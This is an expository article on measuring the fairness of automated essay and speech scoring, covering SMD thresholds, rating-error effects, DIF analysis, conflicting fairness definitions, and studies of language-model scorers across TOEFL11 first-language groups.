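The German speakers' average human score was 0.78 standard deviations above the overall average, so the formula gives −0.17 × 0.78, or −0.13, as in the table. When the researchers drew a smaller sample with the same mix of human scores in every language group, the SMDs for all the scorers except the country-only one fell below 0.02 in absolute value.

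If a test adopted the second scorer, the German speakers' average would fall from 3.35 to 3.16, which would matter to anyone comparing old and new results. To fix this, the developers would need to make the engine more accurate for everyone, especially at the ends of the scale. Loukina and colleagues point out that looking for something odd in how the engine handles German accents would be a mistake.

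The country-only scorer, by contrast, is unfair by design. It gives everyone roughly their country's average score, so a weak speaker from Germany gets a high score and a strong speaker from Japan gets a low one. It still has the best overall score difference of the four, because the errors within each group cancel. The standardised variant of the SMD does flag this scorer, but mainly because its scores are bunched together, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the gaps between countries. Telling the two scorers apart reliably requires comparing test takers of the same proficiency.

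Johnson and McCaffrey add that human scores on real tests are noisy too. If the machine's scores correlate with the true score as strongly as one rater's scores do, both sets of scores shrink equally and the standardised mean difference (SMD) disappears. Noise is therefore most likely to account for an otherwise unexplained SMD when the engine is clearly less accurate than a human rater and the group's average is far from the overall average.

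### The 2012 thresholds

The limits most often applied to these measures come from three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They proposed that:

- quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70;
- agreement between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans;
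- the SMD for all test takers together should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction;
- the SMD for each group should be smaller than 0.10 in either direction.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the simple rationale for the first limit. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, and 0.70 squared is 0.49, so about half the variance in scores comes from the scoring model rather than from error. The limits on the SMD are rules of thumb. A stricter limit for groups makes sense because opposite errors cancel in the overall figure, but scores within that limit can still cause harm. If one group is just under +0.10 and another just above −0.10, the gap between them widens by almost 0.20 standard deviations.

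The 2012 framework also called for comparing groups on how strongly machine and human scores are associated, how reliable the test scores are, and how well machine scores predict an outside criterion. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, only the SMD had an explicit numerical limit, and in their experience it is the most commonly used check. It was the only fairness check required in a competition to score answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils.

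The thresholds are still widely used. ETS built them into RSMTool, free software for developing and evaluating scoring engines, though Madnani and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone in the field accepts all the recommendations. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) cites the 2012 paper for its limits but applies the looser limit of 0.15 both to groups of students and to all students together. All the agency's reading and writing questions met that limit for every group it examined.

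The thresholds have changed less than the way tests use machine scores. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which machine scores complement human ones. A biased engine does less harm when a human also scores the response, but about 72% of the responses in the Texas administration received only a machine score. Johnson and McCaffrey decline to set a general threshold for the newer checks they propose. They instead recommend considering whether the machine score stands alone, what is at stake for test takers, and how much the question contributes to the total score.

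Passing the thresholds also does not guarantee that a machine predicts true scores well. Casabianca and her co-authors examine an alternative that uses a sample of double-scored responses to estimate and remove the effect of rater error:

proportional reduction in mean-squared error = 1 − (average squared gap between machine score and true score) ÷ (variance of true scores)

On this measure, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the machine does no better than giving everyone the average score. One reported question had a value of only 0.25, even though its QWK of 0.86 and SMD of 0.01 were both comfortably within the limits.

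When a group is small, its SMD can pass or fail by chance alone. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the SMD for a group of 100 people has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so a measured value of zero is compatible with a true value at the 0.10 limit. Reducing the margin to ±0.02 takes about 2,500 people. A programme that reports "no group exceeded 0.10" has shown little about its smallest groups unless it also reports the margins.

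### When the human scores are biased

All of these measures treat the human score as the standard. Suppose every rater takes 0.3 points more off group B's essays than the rubric warrants. A machine that learns the penalty perfectly will match the raters, so its SMD, overall score accuracy and overall score difference will all be zero. A machine that follows the rubric instead will score group B 0.3 points higher than the raters do and exceed the 0.10 limit. Johnson and McCaffrey's methods assume that human ratings are fair, and they say it is imperative to check the raters first.

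A machine can copy a penalty that raters apply to a group only if something in the response is linked to the group. Such a link often exists, since earlier research cited by Loukina and her co-authors shows that software can identify a person's first language from written or spoken answers. If raters react to something the machine never receives, such as a name on the paper, the machine cannot learn whom to penalise. It would then score the group higher than the raters do, and the SMD would wrongly indicate that the machine favours the group.

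The evidence on whether raters penalise particular language groups is mixed. Johnson and Lim (2009), in *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*, studied scores on the Michigan English Language Assessment Battery. Most of the raters were native English speakers, but two had Spanish as their first language, one had Korean, and one was bilingual in Filipino and a variety of Chinese. Johnson and Lim divided test takers into 21 language groups and estimated whether each rater was harsher or more lenient than usual towards any group. The differences were minimal for every rater and group, and they formed no pattern related to language.

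This is good evidence that it mattered little which of these raters a test taker got. It is weaker evidence that the raters as a whole were fair, because the method compares them with one another. If all of them had scored Korean speakers 0.3 points too low, the analysis would have attributed the lower scores to weaker writing and found no bias. With only four raters from other language backgrounds, the study also provides little evidence about the effect of any one background. The results may differ for speech, since raters can hear an accent. Madnani and co-authors include raters' linguistic background among the influences on human scores, citing a 2011 study of whether familiarity with a candidate's pronunciation affects ratings in oral interviews.

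Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, studied how training on possibly biased scores affects automated scoring. They used 1,840 essays by high-school students for a Brazilian national examination. Each essay had a score from one rater, who also wrote a comment justifying the score. A linguist compiled lists of Portuguese words and phrases that signal a rater's subjective attitude, such as "unfortunately", "highly" and "somehow", and the researchers measured how close each comment was to each list.

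The researchers then grouped the essays by how far the machine's score was from the rater's and worked out the typical comment for each group. They removed from the training data the essays whose comments differed most from the typical one, which they considered the most suspect. As they removed more training essays, agreement between machine and human scores fell on essays from the original collection. Agreement rose significantly on 50 separate essays, which three linguists with doctorates had scored similarly under instructions to be impartial, until the researchers had removed too many training essays.

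The machine may have done worse on the original essays because it had fewer examples to learn from, because it stopped reproducing biases that remained in the test scores, or both. Having fewer examples cannot explain why it did better on the other 50 essays, so the removed scores were probably worse than average. A better scorer can therefore look worse when it is judged against biased raters' scores. However, Amorim and colleagues identified bias from the wording of comments, not from how raters treated any group of writers, and 50 essays is a small test. The study shows that unreliable or subjective scoring can make a machine's scoring worse, but not that removing suspect scores would close a gap between language groups.

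### Outside criteria

Researchers can avoid relying on the original raters by comparing scores with later performance. Suppose a university uses a writing test for admission and then looks at students' grades in writing courses. Among students with a machine score of 3, those in group A average 2.8 grade points and those in group B average 3.0. The machine score has understated group B's later performance relative to group A's. The university can then repeat the comparison with human scores. If the human scores understate group B's performance to the same extent, the machine may have learned the problem from the raters. If they don't, the problem more likely lies in the machine.

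Course grades have faults of their own as a standard:

- Teachers give the grades and may share the raters' preferences. If both mark down the same dialect, a biased score will predict a biased grade accurately, and the comparison will show nothing wrong.
- Grades also reflect attendance, deadlines and knowledge of the subject. A group whose members work longer hours in paid jobs might earn lower grades for reasons unrelated to writing.
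- Only students whom the university admitted have grades. Those admitted despite a low score usually had other strengths, which may raise their grades above what the score predicts.

Noise creates a further problem, even if grades measure writing perfectly. Take groups A and B again, with true averages of 3.5 and 3.0, and suppose that 80% of the variance in an unbiased score reflects real differences in ability while the rest is noise. A student's expected true ability is then:

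expected ability = group average + 0.8 × (score − group's average score)

For a student with a score of 3, this gives 3.1 in group A and 3.0 in group B. The same score corresponds to higher ability in group A because more of that group's low scores result from bad luck. Although the scorer treats everyone alike, group A's students will therefore earn slightly better grades than group B's students with the same scores, and the university might conclude that the test favours group B.

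The same effect can hide a real bias. If the scorer took 0.125 points off every member of group B, the group's average score would fall to 2.875, and a group B student who scored 3 would have an expected ability of 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 3.1. A group A student with the same score has the same expected ability, so the comparison with grades would not reveal the bias.

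## Comparing test takers of equal ability

Researchers can compare people from different groups who are equally good at what the test measures, without waiting for course grades. Average scores for whole groups can differ because one group is more proficient. If Spanish and Japanese speakers with the same English proficiency still receive different machine scores on average, a difference in their English cannot explain the gap.

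Researchers can't observe proficiency directly, so they usually match test takers on their total test score or a human rater's score. Both contain errors, which can hide a scorer's bias or make a fair scorer look biased.

### Matching on the total score

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of succeeding on it. The idea dates from the late 1970s, and the makers of the SAT, GRE and other large American tests now check for DIF routinely. A common method for tasks marked right or wrong is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which has four steps:

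1. Choose a reference group and a focal group, the one that may be at a disadvantage.
2. Sort everyone into bands by total score.
3. Within each band, count how many people in each group got the task right and wrong.
4. Pool the bands into a single odds ratio.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula, where each sum runs over all the bands:

odds ratio = sum of (reference right × focal wrong ÷ people in band) ÷ sum of (reference wrong × focal right ÷ people in band)

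A ratio of 1 means no DIF. Test makers often convert the ratio to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, so that a negative value means the task is harder for the focal group.

Suppose a machine marks a science answer right or wrong, with fluent pupils as the reference group and English learners as the focal group.

| Total score | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Learners, right | Learners, wrong |
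|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| High | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Overall, 67% of the fluent pupils and 50% of the English learners got the task right, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap is 10 points in the low band (50% against 40%) and 8 points in the high band (75% against 67%), so about half of the overall gap arises because a larger share of the English learners are in the low band. The task is still harder for English learners than for fluent pupils with similar totals, with an odds ratio of 1.5, or −0.95 on the converted scale.

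Matching test takers by total score works only if the total is a fair measure of ability. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), researchers must either know each person's ability or estimate it from "anchor" items that are themselves free of DIF. Machine scoring can undermine this requirement. If one engine scores every task and scores one group 0.3 points too low on each, the group's totals fall too, and each task looks fair compared with the others. Researchers can avoid this problem by matching on multiple-choice questions or human-scored tasks, provided these measure the same ability.

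DIF analysis also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. The science question about ice described earlier, which English learners misread, would show DIF even with a perfect scorer. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) makes the general point that DIF is useful for detecting disparities but mixes direct effects of group membership with indirect effects and confounding. Test developers usually have experts review a flagged task before revising or removing it.

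### Matching on the human score

To study the scorer separately from the question, researchers can match responses to the same task on their human scores. The gap in machine scores that remains between the groups is the conditional score difference. Loukina and colleagues measure it in the following steps:

1. Subtract the human score from the machine score to get the error for each response.
2. Use regression to predict the error from the human score alone, and note R².
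3. Add the test taker's first language to the regression and note the new R².
4. Take the increase in R² as the conditional score difference, and test whether it is larger than chance would produce.

The increase in R² shows how much first language matters overall. The regression also estimates how many points each language group gains or loses.

A score often matters because of a decision that follows from it, such as whether a pupil passes or a response goes to a human rater. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, extend DIF from test items to decisions of this kind. They match people on a "fair attribute", a variable that may legitimately influence the decision. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning if people with the same fair attribute but from different groups have different chances of receiving the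 decision. One of their three procedures works as follows:

1. Choose the decision, the groups and the fair attribute.
2. Fit the model: log-odds of the decision = a + b × attribute + c × group + d × attribute × group.
3. Test whether c and d are both zero.

If c and d are both zero, the algorithm is fair by this definition. If only c differs from zero, one group has the same advantage, in log-odds, at every level of the attribute. If d differs from zero, the advantage changes with the level and may reverse. For example, a pass/fail engine might favour group A among weak writers and group B among strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Suk and Han also adapt, has little power to detect this pattern because the opposite advantages can cancel when it pools the bands. Their third procedure uses machine learning to predict the decision from the fair attribute alone, then compares the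 prediction errors of the two groups.

Suk and Han tried these procedures on a program that predicted which of 11,532 American pupils would have to repeat kindergarten. They matched pupils on a summary of six achievement tests and varied the predicted probability at which the program recommended repeating the year. The procedures found unequal treatment by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds of 0.40 and below, and Suk and Han concluded that a higher threshold could remove it. That conclusion may be too generous, since at a higher threshold the program recommends that fewer pupils repeat the year, which makes a difference harder to detect. Still, the same predictions can pass or fail a fairness check depending on the threshold, so a test with a pass mark needs a check at that mark as well as on the scores.

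### How rating error imitates bias

Matching test takers on human scores would work perfectly if those scores contained no error. On a real test, two people with the same human score can have different true scores, and the difference tends to correlate with group membership.

Suppose group A has an average true score of 4 and group B an average of 3. Human scores have a reliability of 0.7 within each group, which means that 70% of the variance in human scores reflects real differences in the responses and 30% is rating error. Now take everyone whom a human rater scored 3.5. As in the earlier comparison with course grades, more of the group A members with this score were unlucky. The expected true scores are:

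group A: 4 + 0.7 × (3.5 − 4) = 3.65

group B: 3 + 0.7 × (3.5 − 3) = 3.35

A perfect machine would report the true scores. Among people matched on a human score of 3.5, it would give group A an average of 3.65 and group B an average of 3.35, and a researcher would conclude that it favours group A by 0.30 points. The gap has the same size at every human score:

false gap = (1 − reliability) × difference between the groups' average true scores

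If a second human rater scored the same responses fairly, their scores would show the same gap of 0.30. Programmes that score some responses twice can therefore check the machine by running the second human's scores through the same analysis. If the two gaps are about the same, the machine's gap is only weak evidence that it is unfair.

Rating error can also hide bias. If a machine scored everyone in group B 0.30 points too high, this bias would cancel the false gap, and people with the same human score would receive the same average machine score in both groups.

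The total scores in a DIF analysis and the fair attribute in Suk and Han's framework also contain errors and can produce false gaps in the same way. The total score on a long test is more reliable than the score on a single essay, so the problem is usually worst when researchers match on one human rating.

### Correcting for rating error

Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, proposed a test that allows for this error. Johnson and McCaffrey summarise it in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book. The test replaces the human score with a single number that combines the human and machine scores and keeps all the information they contain about the true score.

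If the machine is as noisy as a human rater and uses the same scale, the combined number is the average of the two scores. Among test takers whose two scores average 3.5, a fair machine's score is as likely to be above the human's as below it, whatever their true score. The average machine score is therefore 3.5 in both groups, and the false gap disappears. If one score is more precise, it gets more weight in the combined number.

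In the chapter, Johnson and McCaffrey develop two further methods. One of them, errors-in-variables regression, corrects the ordinary regression directly. In the example, suppose that human scores within each group have a variance of 1, made up of 0.7 from true scores and 0.3 from rating error. The ordinary regression calculates how fast machine scores rise with human scores and then how much of the difference between the groups is left over:

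slope = covariance of machine and human scores ÷ variance of human scores = 0.7 ÷ 1 = 0.7

gap = difference in machine averages − slope × difference in human averages = 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3

Rating error inflates the variance of the human scores and so makes the slope too shallow. The correction subtracts the error variance before dividing:

corrected slope = 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1

corrected gap = 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

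The following table applies both calculations to the perfect machine and to two biased ones. A positive gap favours group A.

| Machine | Difference in machine averages | Ordinary gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true score | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Scores group B 0.2 too low | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Scores group B 0.3 too high | 0.7 | 0 | −0.30 |

The correction requires an estimate of the error variance, so at least some responses need two human scores. Two ratings of the same response differ only through rating error, so the average squared difference between them is twice the error variance. An average squared difference of 0.6 gives the 0.3 used above. The estimate needs to be fairly accurate. If the researchers estimated the error variance as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the corrected slope would be 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875, and the perfect machine would still show a false gap of about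 0.13.

The double-scored responses should also be a random sample. Many programmes use a second rater when the human and machine scores disagree, and these responses are likely to have unusually large rating errors. Estimating the error variance from them would overcorrect the gap.

For these methods, Johnson and McCaffrey assume that human scores are fair, that different raters' errors are independent, and that ratings are equally noisy for every group. If raters find one group's handwriting or accent harder to follow, their scores for that group may be noisier, in which case a single correction will not work for both groups.

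Their other method, structural equation modelling, tests whether machine scores relate to true scores in the same way in every group. It compares a model that assumes they do with one that lets the relationship differ. The method can detect a machine that exaggerates score differences within one group or is less precise for one group, but its standard test assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

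Johnson and McCaffrey tried both methods on three questions about a reading passage, each with 16,200 to 18,500 responses from American middle-school pupils. About 5% of the responses had a second human score. The scoring model was deliberately simple and used only which pairs of adjacent characters appeared in an answer. They found statistically significant unfairness on all three questions with structural equation modelling and on two with errors-in-variables regression. But with so many responses, even small gaps can be statistically significant. The largest gap between any two racial or ethnic groups was 0.06 standard deviations on one question and 0.10 on another.

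On the third question, which asked pupils to argue which of two positions was more persuasive, the largest gap was 0.32 standard deviations. After the correction for rating error, the machine favoured Asian pupils over American Indian and Alaska Native pupils by 0.22 points on a four-point scale. The five character pairs that helped Asian pupils most, including "tw" and "mo", explained part of this difference. Four of them occur in words from the question, such as "two" and "more", which Asian pupils repeated more often. Asian pupils' answers also contained an average of 127 distinct pairs, compared with 82, which alone accounted for about 0.07 points. Subject experts would need to judge whether repeating the question's words deserved any credit under the rubric.

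Even with perfect human scores, a similar false gap can appear when a test has several tasks. A writer's true score on one essay depends on both overall writing ability and how well the topic suited them. Suppose a machine's scores reflect overall ability but not the effect of the topic. Among people with the same true score on that essay, members of the stronger group will tend to have higher overall ability and so get higher machine scores. Johnson and McCaffrey's analysis allows for a machine failing the check on a single task while being fair as a measure of overall ability. A programme that reports only a total should therefore also check the total.

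### Why two fair definitions conflict

A fair machine can also have noisy scores. Suppose a machine gives people with the same true score the same average score in both groups, and its reliability is 0.7 within each group. As in the human example, people with a machine score of 3.5 then have an expected true score of 3.65 in group A and 3.35 in group B.

The machine meets a criterion called separation, because machine scores do not depend on group among people with the same true score. It fails sufficiency, which requires that true scores not depend on group among people with the same machine score. The Standards require that irrelevant characteristics not affect scores and that scores mean the same thing for everyone. If "mean the same thing" implies that people with the same score have the same expected ability, a noisy test cannot fully meet both requirements when the groups differ in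 ability.

A programme could achieve sufficiency by reporting each person's expected true score, calculated from the machine score and the group's average. A machine score of 3.5 would become 3.65 for members of group A and 3.35 for members of group B. But the conflict would remain, because two people who wrote equally good essays, each with a true score of 3.5, would receive reported scores that differed by 0.30 on average because they belonged to different groups.

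The gap disappears if the scores contain no error or if the groups have the same average ability. The two criteria agree fully only if the scores contain no error or both groups have the same distribution of ability, since groups with equal averages can still differ in spread. More reliable scores reduce the conflict. In the example, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when reliability rises to 0.9, so adding tasks or raters improves fairness by both criteria.

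Testing researchers found this conflict decades before computer scientists did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to T. Anne Cleary, who worked at ETS and published an influential definition of test bias in 1968. Cleary used one regression line to predict a later result, such as college grades, from everyone's test scores. The test was biased for a group if the line consistently predicted results that were too high or too low for its members. Her definition is close to sufficiency because it compares people with the same score.

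The fair but noisy machine is biased under Cleary's definition. If the groups are the same size, the common line predicts a true score of 3.5 for everyone who scores 3.5, which is 0.15 too low for group A and 0.15 too high for group B. Cleary found little evidence of bias when comparing SAT scores with grades at three colleges, but larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Noise in the scores can produce that pattern on its own when one group has a lower average, though other causes are possible.

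In 1971 Richard Darlington put the competing definitions into the same mathematical form, using three correlations: between group and ability, between test score and ability, and between group and test score. Suppose the correlation between group and ability is 0.2 and the correlation between test score and ability is 0.8. A fair correlation between group and test score would then be:

Cleary's definition: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

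separation: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The two give the same result only if the test measures ability perfectly or if group and ability are uncorrelated. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Darlington's formulas correspond exactly to the modern criteria only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

Later proofs about algorithms reached similar conclusions for yes/no decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified, and a test passes 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in each group. Equally qualified people have equal chances of passing, so separation holds. In group A, 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people pass, so 86% of those who pass are qualified. In group B, 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people pass, so only 63% are qualified. An employer might therefore trust a pass from group B less. Suk and Han conclude that no algorithm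 can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, citing papers published between 2017 and 2021 by Chouldechova, by Kleinberg and co-authors, and by Berk and co-authors.

One way to resolve the conflict is race-norming, which ranks applicants within their own ethnic group. The US federal employment service began doing this in 1981, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. Similar objections apply to any scorer that adds or removes points based on a test taker's group.

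### Which scorer looks fair depends on the measure

Loukina and colleagues showed that a scorer can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Of the four simulated scorers described earlier, only the one based solely on the test taker's country had a significant conditional score difference. It had looked like the fairest of the four on overall score difference, but once the researchers controlled for the human score, first language explained a further 21% of the variation in its errors. Rating error, which usually complicates such comparisons, was not a problem here because the simulation treated human scores as correct.

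The scorer that assigned random scores passed the conditional check because its scores were equally uninformative for every group. The conditional score difference therefore means little unless the scorer is accurate.

The researchers then compared three versions of a real engine for spoken English. They trained the engine on 19,942 of the responses from the simulation and tested it on the other 6,768. The standard version used 77 measurements of delivery, grammar and vocabulary. The second used six separate models, one for each first language. The third used only the 34 of those measurements for which first language explained no more than 3% of the variation after matching on human scores. The last three columns of the table show how much of the variation in errors first language explained.

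| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate models | 0.72 | 0.3% | not significant | 13.5% |
| Reduced measurements | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The version with separate models looks fairest on the overall score difference and least fair on the conditional score difference. Each model is fitted to one language group, so its predictions centre on that group's average and its errors cancel out across the group. But a German speaker and a Japanese speaker whose speech produced identical measurements could receive different scores, much like the writers whose reported scores depended on their group's average. Removing measurements reversed the ranking and reduced accuracy somewhat.

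Relative to human scores, the standard engine scored German speakers 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers overall, but 0.16 points higher among people with the same human score. The overall figure reflects a noisy engine's tendency to pull the scores of a high-scoring group, here German speakers, towards the average.

Some of the conditional differences probably come from rating error, a problem with this method that Johnson and McCaffrey warn about. Two human ratings of the same spoken response correlated at only 0.66. If that is the reliability of one rating, German speakers' expected true scores would be (1 − 0.66) × (3.35 − 2.92), or about 0.15 points, higher than those of Spanish speakers with the same human score. Japanese speakers' expected true scores would be about 0.21 points lower, compared with a measured gap of 0.33. This calculation is rough because reliability within each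 language group is probably lower than 0.66 and the engine's scores would reflect only part of a difference in true scores. Even so, rating error could account for most of the German speakers' apparent advantage and more than half of the Japanese speakers' apparent disadvantage.

The same problem affects the engine with fewer measurements. A measurement that closely tracks true proficiency will differ between language groups even among people with the same human score, because the groups' true scores differ. So the 3% rule may have removed some of the best measurements along with the unfair ones, which would help explain the loss of accuracy.

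Litman and co-authors found in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* that different types of scorer had different biases, which suggests that a programme cannot assume any one type is fair to everyone. The study's evidence on race is limited because only the African American group was large enough to analyse. The 22% of pupils who identified as Hispanic and the 11.5% who identified as Native American were too few. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test that is meant to work better in small samples.

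### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what a testing programme or its users need to know.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would replacing human scores change a group's average? | Average error or SMD | Noise alone can shift a group's average |
| Is the machine equally precise for every group? | Overall score accuracy | Does not show who gains or loses |
| Do equally good responses get equal machine scores? | Conditional score difference, corrected for rating error | Needs fair raters and double-scored responses |
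| Is one task unusually hard for a group? | DIF | Misses a bias that affects every task equally |
| Do people with the same relevant qualities get the same decision? | Differential algorithmic functioning | Depends on the choice of fair attribute and its reliability |
| Does a score predict the same later result in every group? | Cleary's regression | Noise can make a fair test look biased |

Loukina and colleagues suggest that equal precision might matter most if each country used its own results and nobody compared them. They consider a conditional score difference unacceptable in a high-stakes international test, where people from different countries compete on the same scale. For such a test, the corrected conditional score difference is the most direct check on whether the machine applies the rubric uniformly. A university that uses the scores to predict performance also has reason to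 examine Cleary's regression, but a gap in that regression would not by itself justify changing how the machine scores essays.

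## First language and machine scores

Few studies have compared language models' scores across test takers' first languages. Gayed published one in July 2026 that covers 11 languages and uses the fine-tuned Gemma 3 model described earlier. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL11, a public collection of TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 with 1,100 essays for each language. The essays answer eight questions, such as whether young people enjoy life more than older people do. None of these questions appeared in the model's training data.

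The collection leaves out the raters' half-point scores and gives only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands, which matched the raters' bands for 78% of the essays. QWK was 0.702, just above the 0.70 minimum in the 2012 thresholds, and varied little between questions. The model tended to score towards the middle of the scale, placing 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones in the medium band. The model and the raters differed by two bands on only two essays. Both essays break off in mid-sentence, and Gayed could not tell whether the writers had left them unfinished or part of the text was lost from the collection.

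### Eleven languages in three bands

Gayed then looked at the model's half-point scores within each band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones.

Gayed compared individual languages by expressing each essay's machine score in standard deviations from the average for its band, then averaging the results for each language. The table gives these offsets, along with how many of each language's essays the human raters had placed in the high band and how many essays by its speakers were in the model's training set.

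| First language | Share in high band | Offset | Training essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 50 |
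| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 56 |

With 1,100 essays per language, chance would rarely move an offset by more than about 0.06, so it does not explain most of these differences in the model's scores. The order of the languages was also nearly the same in all three bands, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96.

The offsets affect which essays the model places in the correct band. Of the essays that raters put in the high band, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. If a university had required a high-band score from the model, nearly half of these Japanese speakers would have missed it. In the low band, where lower scores bring the model closer to the raters, it agreed on 66% of the East Asian essays and 48% of the European ones, and it placed almost all the other European essays in the medium band. These differences don't show up in overall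 agreement, which was 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

The training set contained 83 essays by Chinese speakers and only 5 by Italian speakers, but this imbalance does not seem to explain the offsets. Gayed checked whether languages with more training essays received higher scores and found a correlation of −0.43, which is in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers of training essays but offsets of −0.34 and +0.11. The offsets also do not seem to result from unfamiliarity, since the three languages with the fewest training essays (Italian, Telugu and Turkish) have some of the smallest offsets.

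This test rules out the number of training essays as the main cause, but not the scores on those essays. If the raters of the 480 training essays had been a little harsh towards Korean speakers, the model could have learned the same harshness from the 56 examples.

### Could the pattern arise without bias?

The offsets closely track the human raters' scores for each group. Gayed does not report the correlation between a language's share of high-band essays and its offset, but it is 0.94 when calculated from the table. Region matches the offsets less closely. Hindi is neither European nor East Asian, yet its speakers wrote the second-largest share of high-band essays and have the third-highest offset. Italian speakers received lower human ratings than other Europeans, and their offset is close to zero.

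Much of the regional gap disappears once proficiency is taken into account. The four European languages average 0.55 within-band standard deviations above the three East Asian ones. A straight line fitted to all 11 languages, predicting each language's average score from its share of high-band essays, leaves only 0.15 standard deviations of that gap unexplained.

A fair model could produce such a pattern in two ways. The first arises because the bands are wide. Only 38% of German speakers' essays are in the medium band and most of the rest are above it, so the German essays in this band are probably mostly 3s and 3.5s. For Japanese speakers, 21% of essays are below the medium band and 17% are above it, so the essays in the band are probably spread more evenly from 2.5 to 3.5. A machine that copied the raters' half-point scores exactly would still give the German essays a higher average within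 the band.

The other is rating error, which makes the stronger group look favoured whenever researchers match people on human scores. In the medium band, more German essays than Japanese essays deserved a 4 but had slightly harsh raters.

The table roughly estimates how large these effects could be. It gives the gap between European and East Asian writers that a perfectly fair machine would show, assuming that the human scores for each language follow a bell curve that fits its shares of low, medium and high essays.

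| | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide bands, no rating error | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Wide bands, reliability 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Wide bands, reliability 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gap in Gayed's data | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On these assumptions, wide bands and rating error explain most of the gap in the high band and about half of it in the other two. The rest may be bias, or it may arise because the model measures general writing ability better than it measures how well a writer handled a particular question, which creates a similar false gap.

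The correlation of 0.94 does not rule out bias, because a biased model could produce it too. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no articles, and their speakers often leave them out in English. If the model deducts more for a missing article than the rubric warrants, a group that makes many such errors will have a lower offset. It will also have fewer high-band essays, because human raters deduct for the same errors. Adjusting for proficiency would then remove part of the bias along with the false gap.

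Gayed considers both readings possible and says that ETS's original half-point scores, or an independent second rating of a sample of the essays, would help decide between them. Comparing essays with the same half-point score would remove the effect of wide bands. Removing the effect of rating error as well would take at least two separate ratings per essay. If the offsets then shrank to almost nothing, the model would be reproducing the raters' judgments faithfully, though the raters themselves might still have been unfair to speakers of some languages.

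### A second model on the same essays

Another study of the TOEFL11 essays gives some evidence that the shift in favour of German speakers is real. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Gayed reports that the model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, with the largest difference for German speakers (SMD = +0.29). It met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

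Wide bands and rating error do not easily explain the German figure, because it compares the group's average machine score with its average human score and does not match essays on the human score. A noisy but fair machine would lower the average of a strong group, but German speakers, the strongest of the four groups, had a higher average from the machine than from human raters.

However, Liu, Qi and Lu trained their model on 2,640 essays from the same collection, covering the same questions and the same four languages, so the result may partly reflect what that training set contained. Some combinations of language and level also had as few as four essays, so there is very little evidence behind findings such as the model moving all four low-level German essays up to medium.

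Gayed takes the agreement between two different models as a sign that both respond to something in German speakers' writing. That is plausible, but both studies use the same essays and compare the models with the same ETS ratings. If ETS's raters had been slightly harsh on German speakers in 2006 and 2007, a model that applied the rubric more evenly would appear to favour them in both studies.

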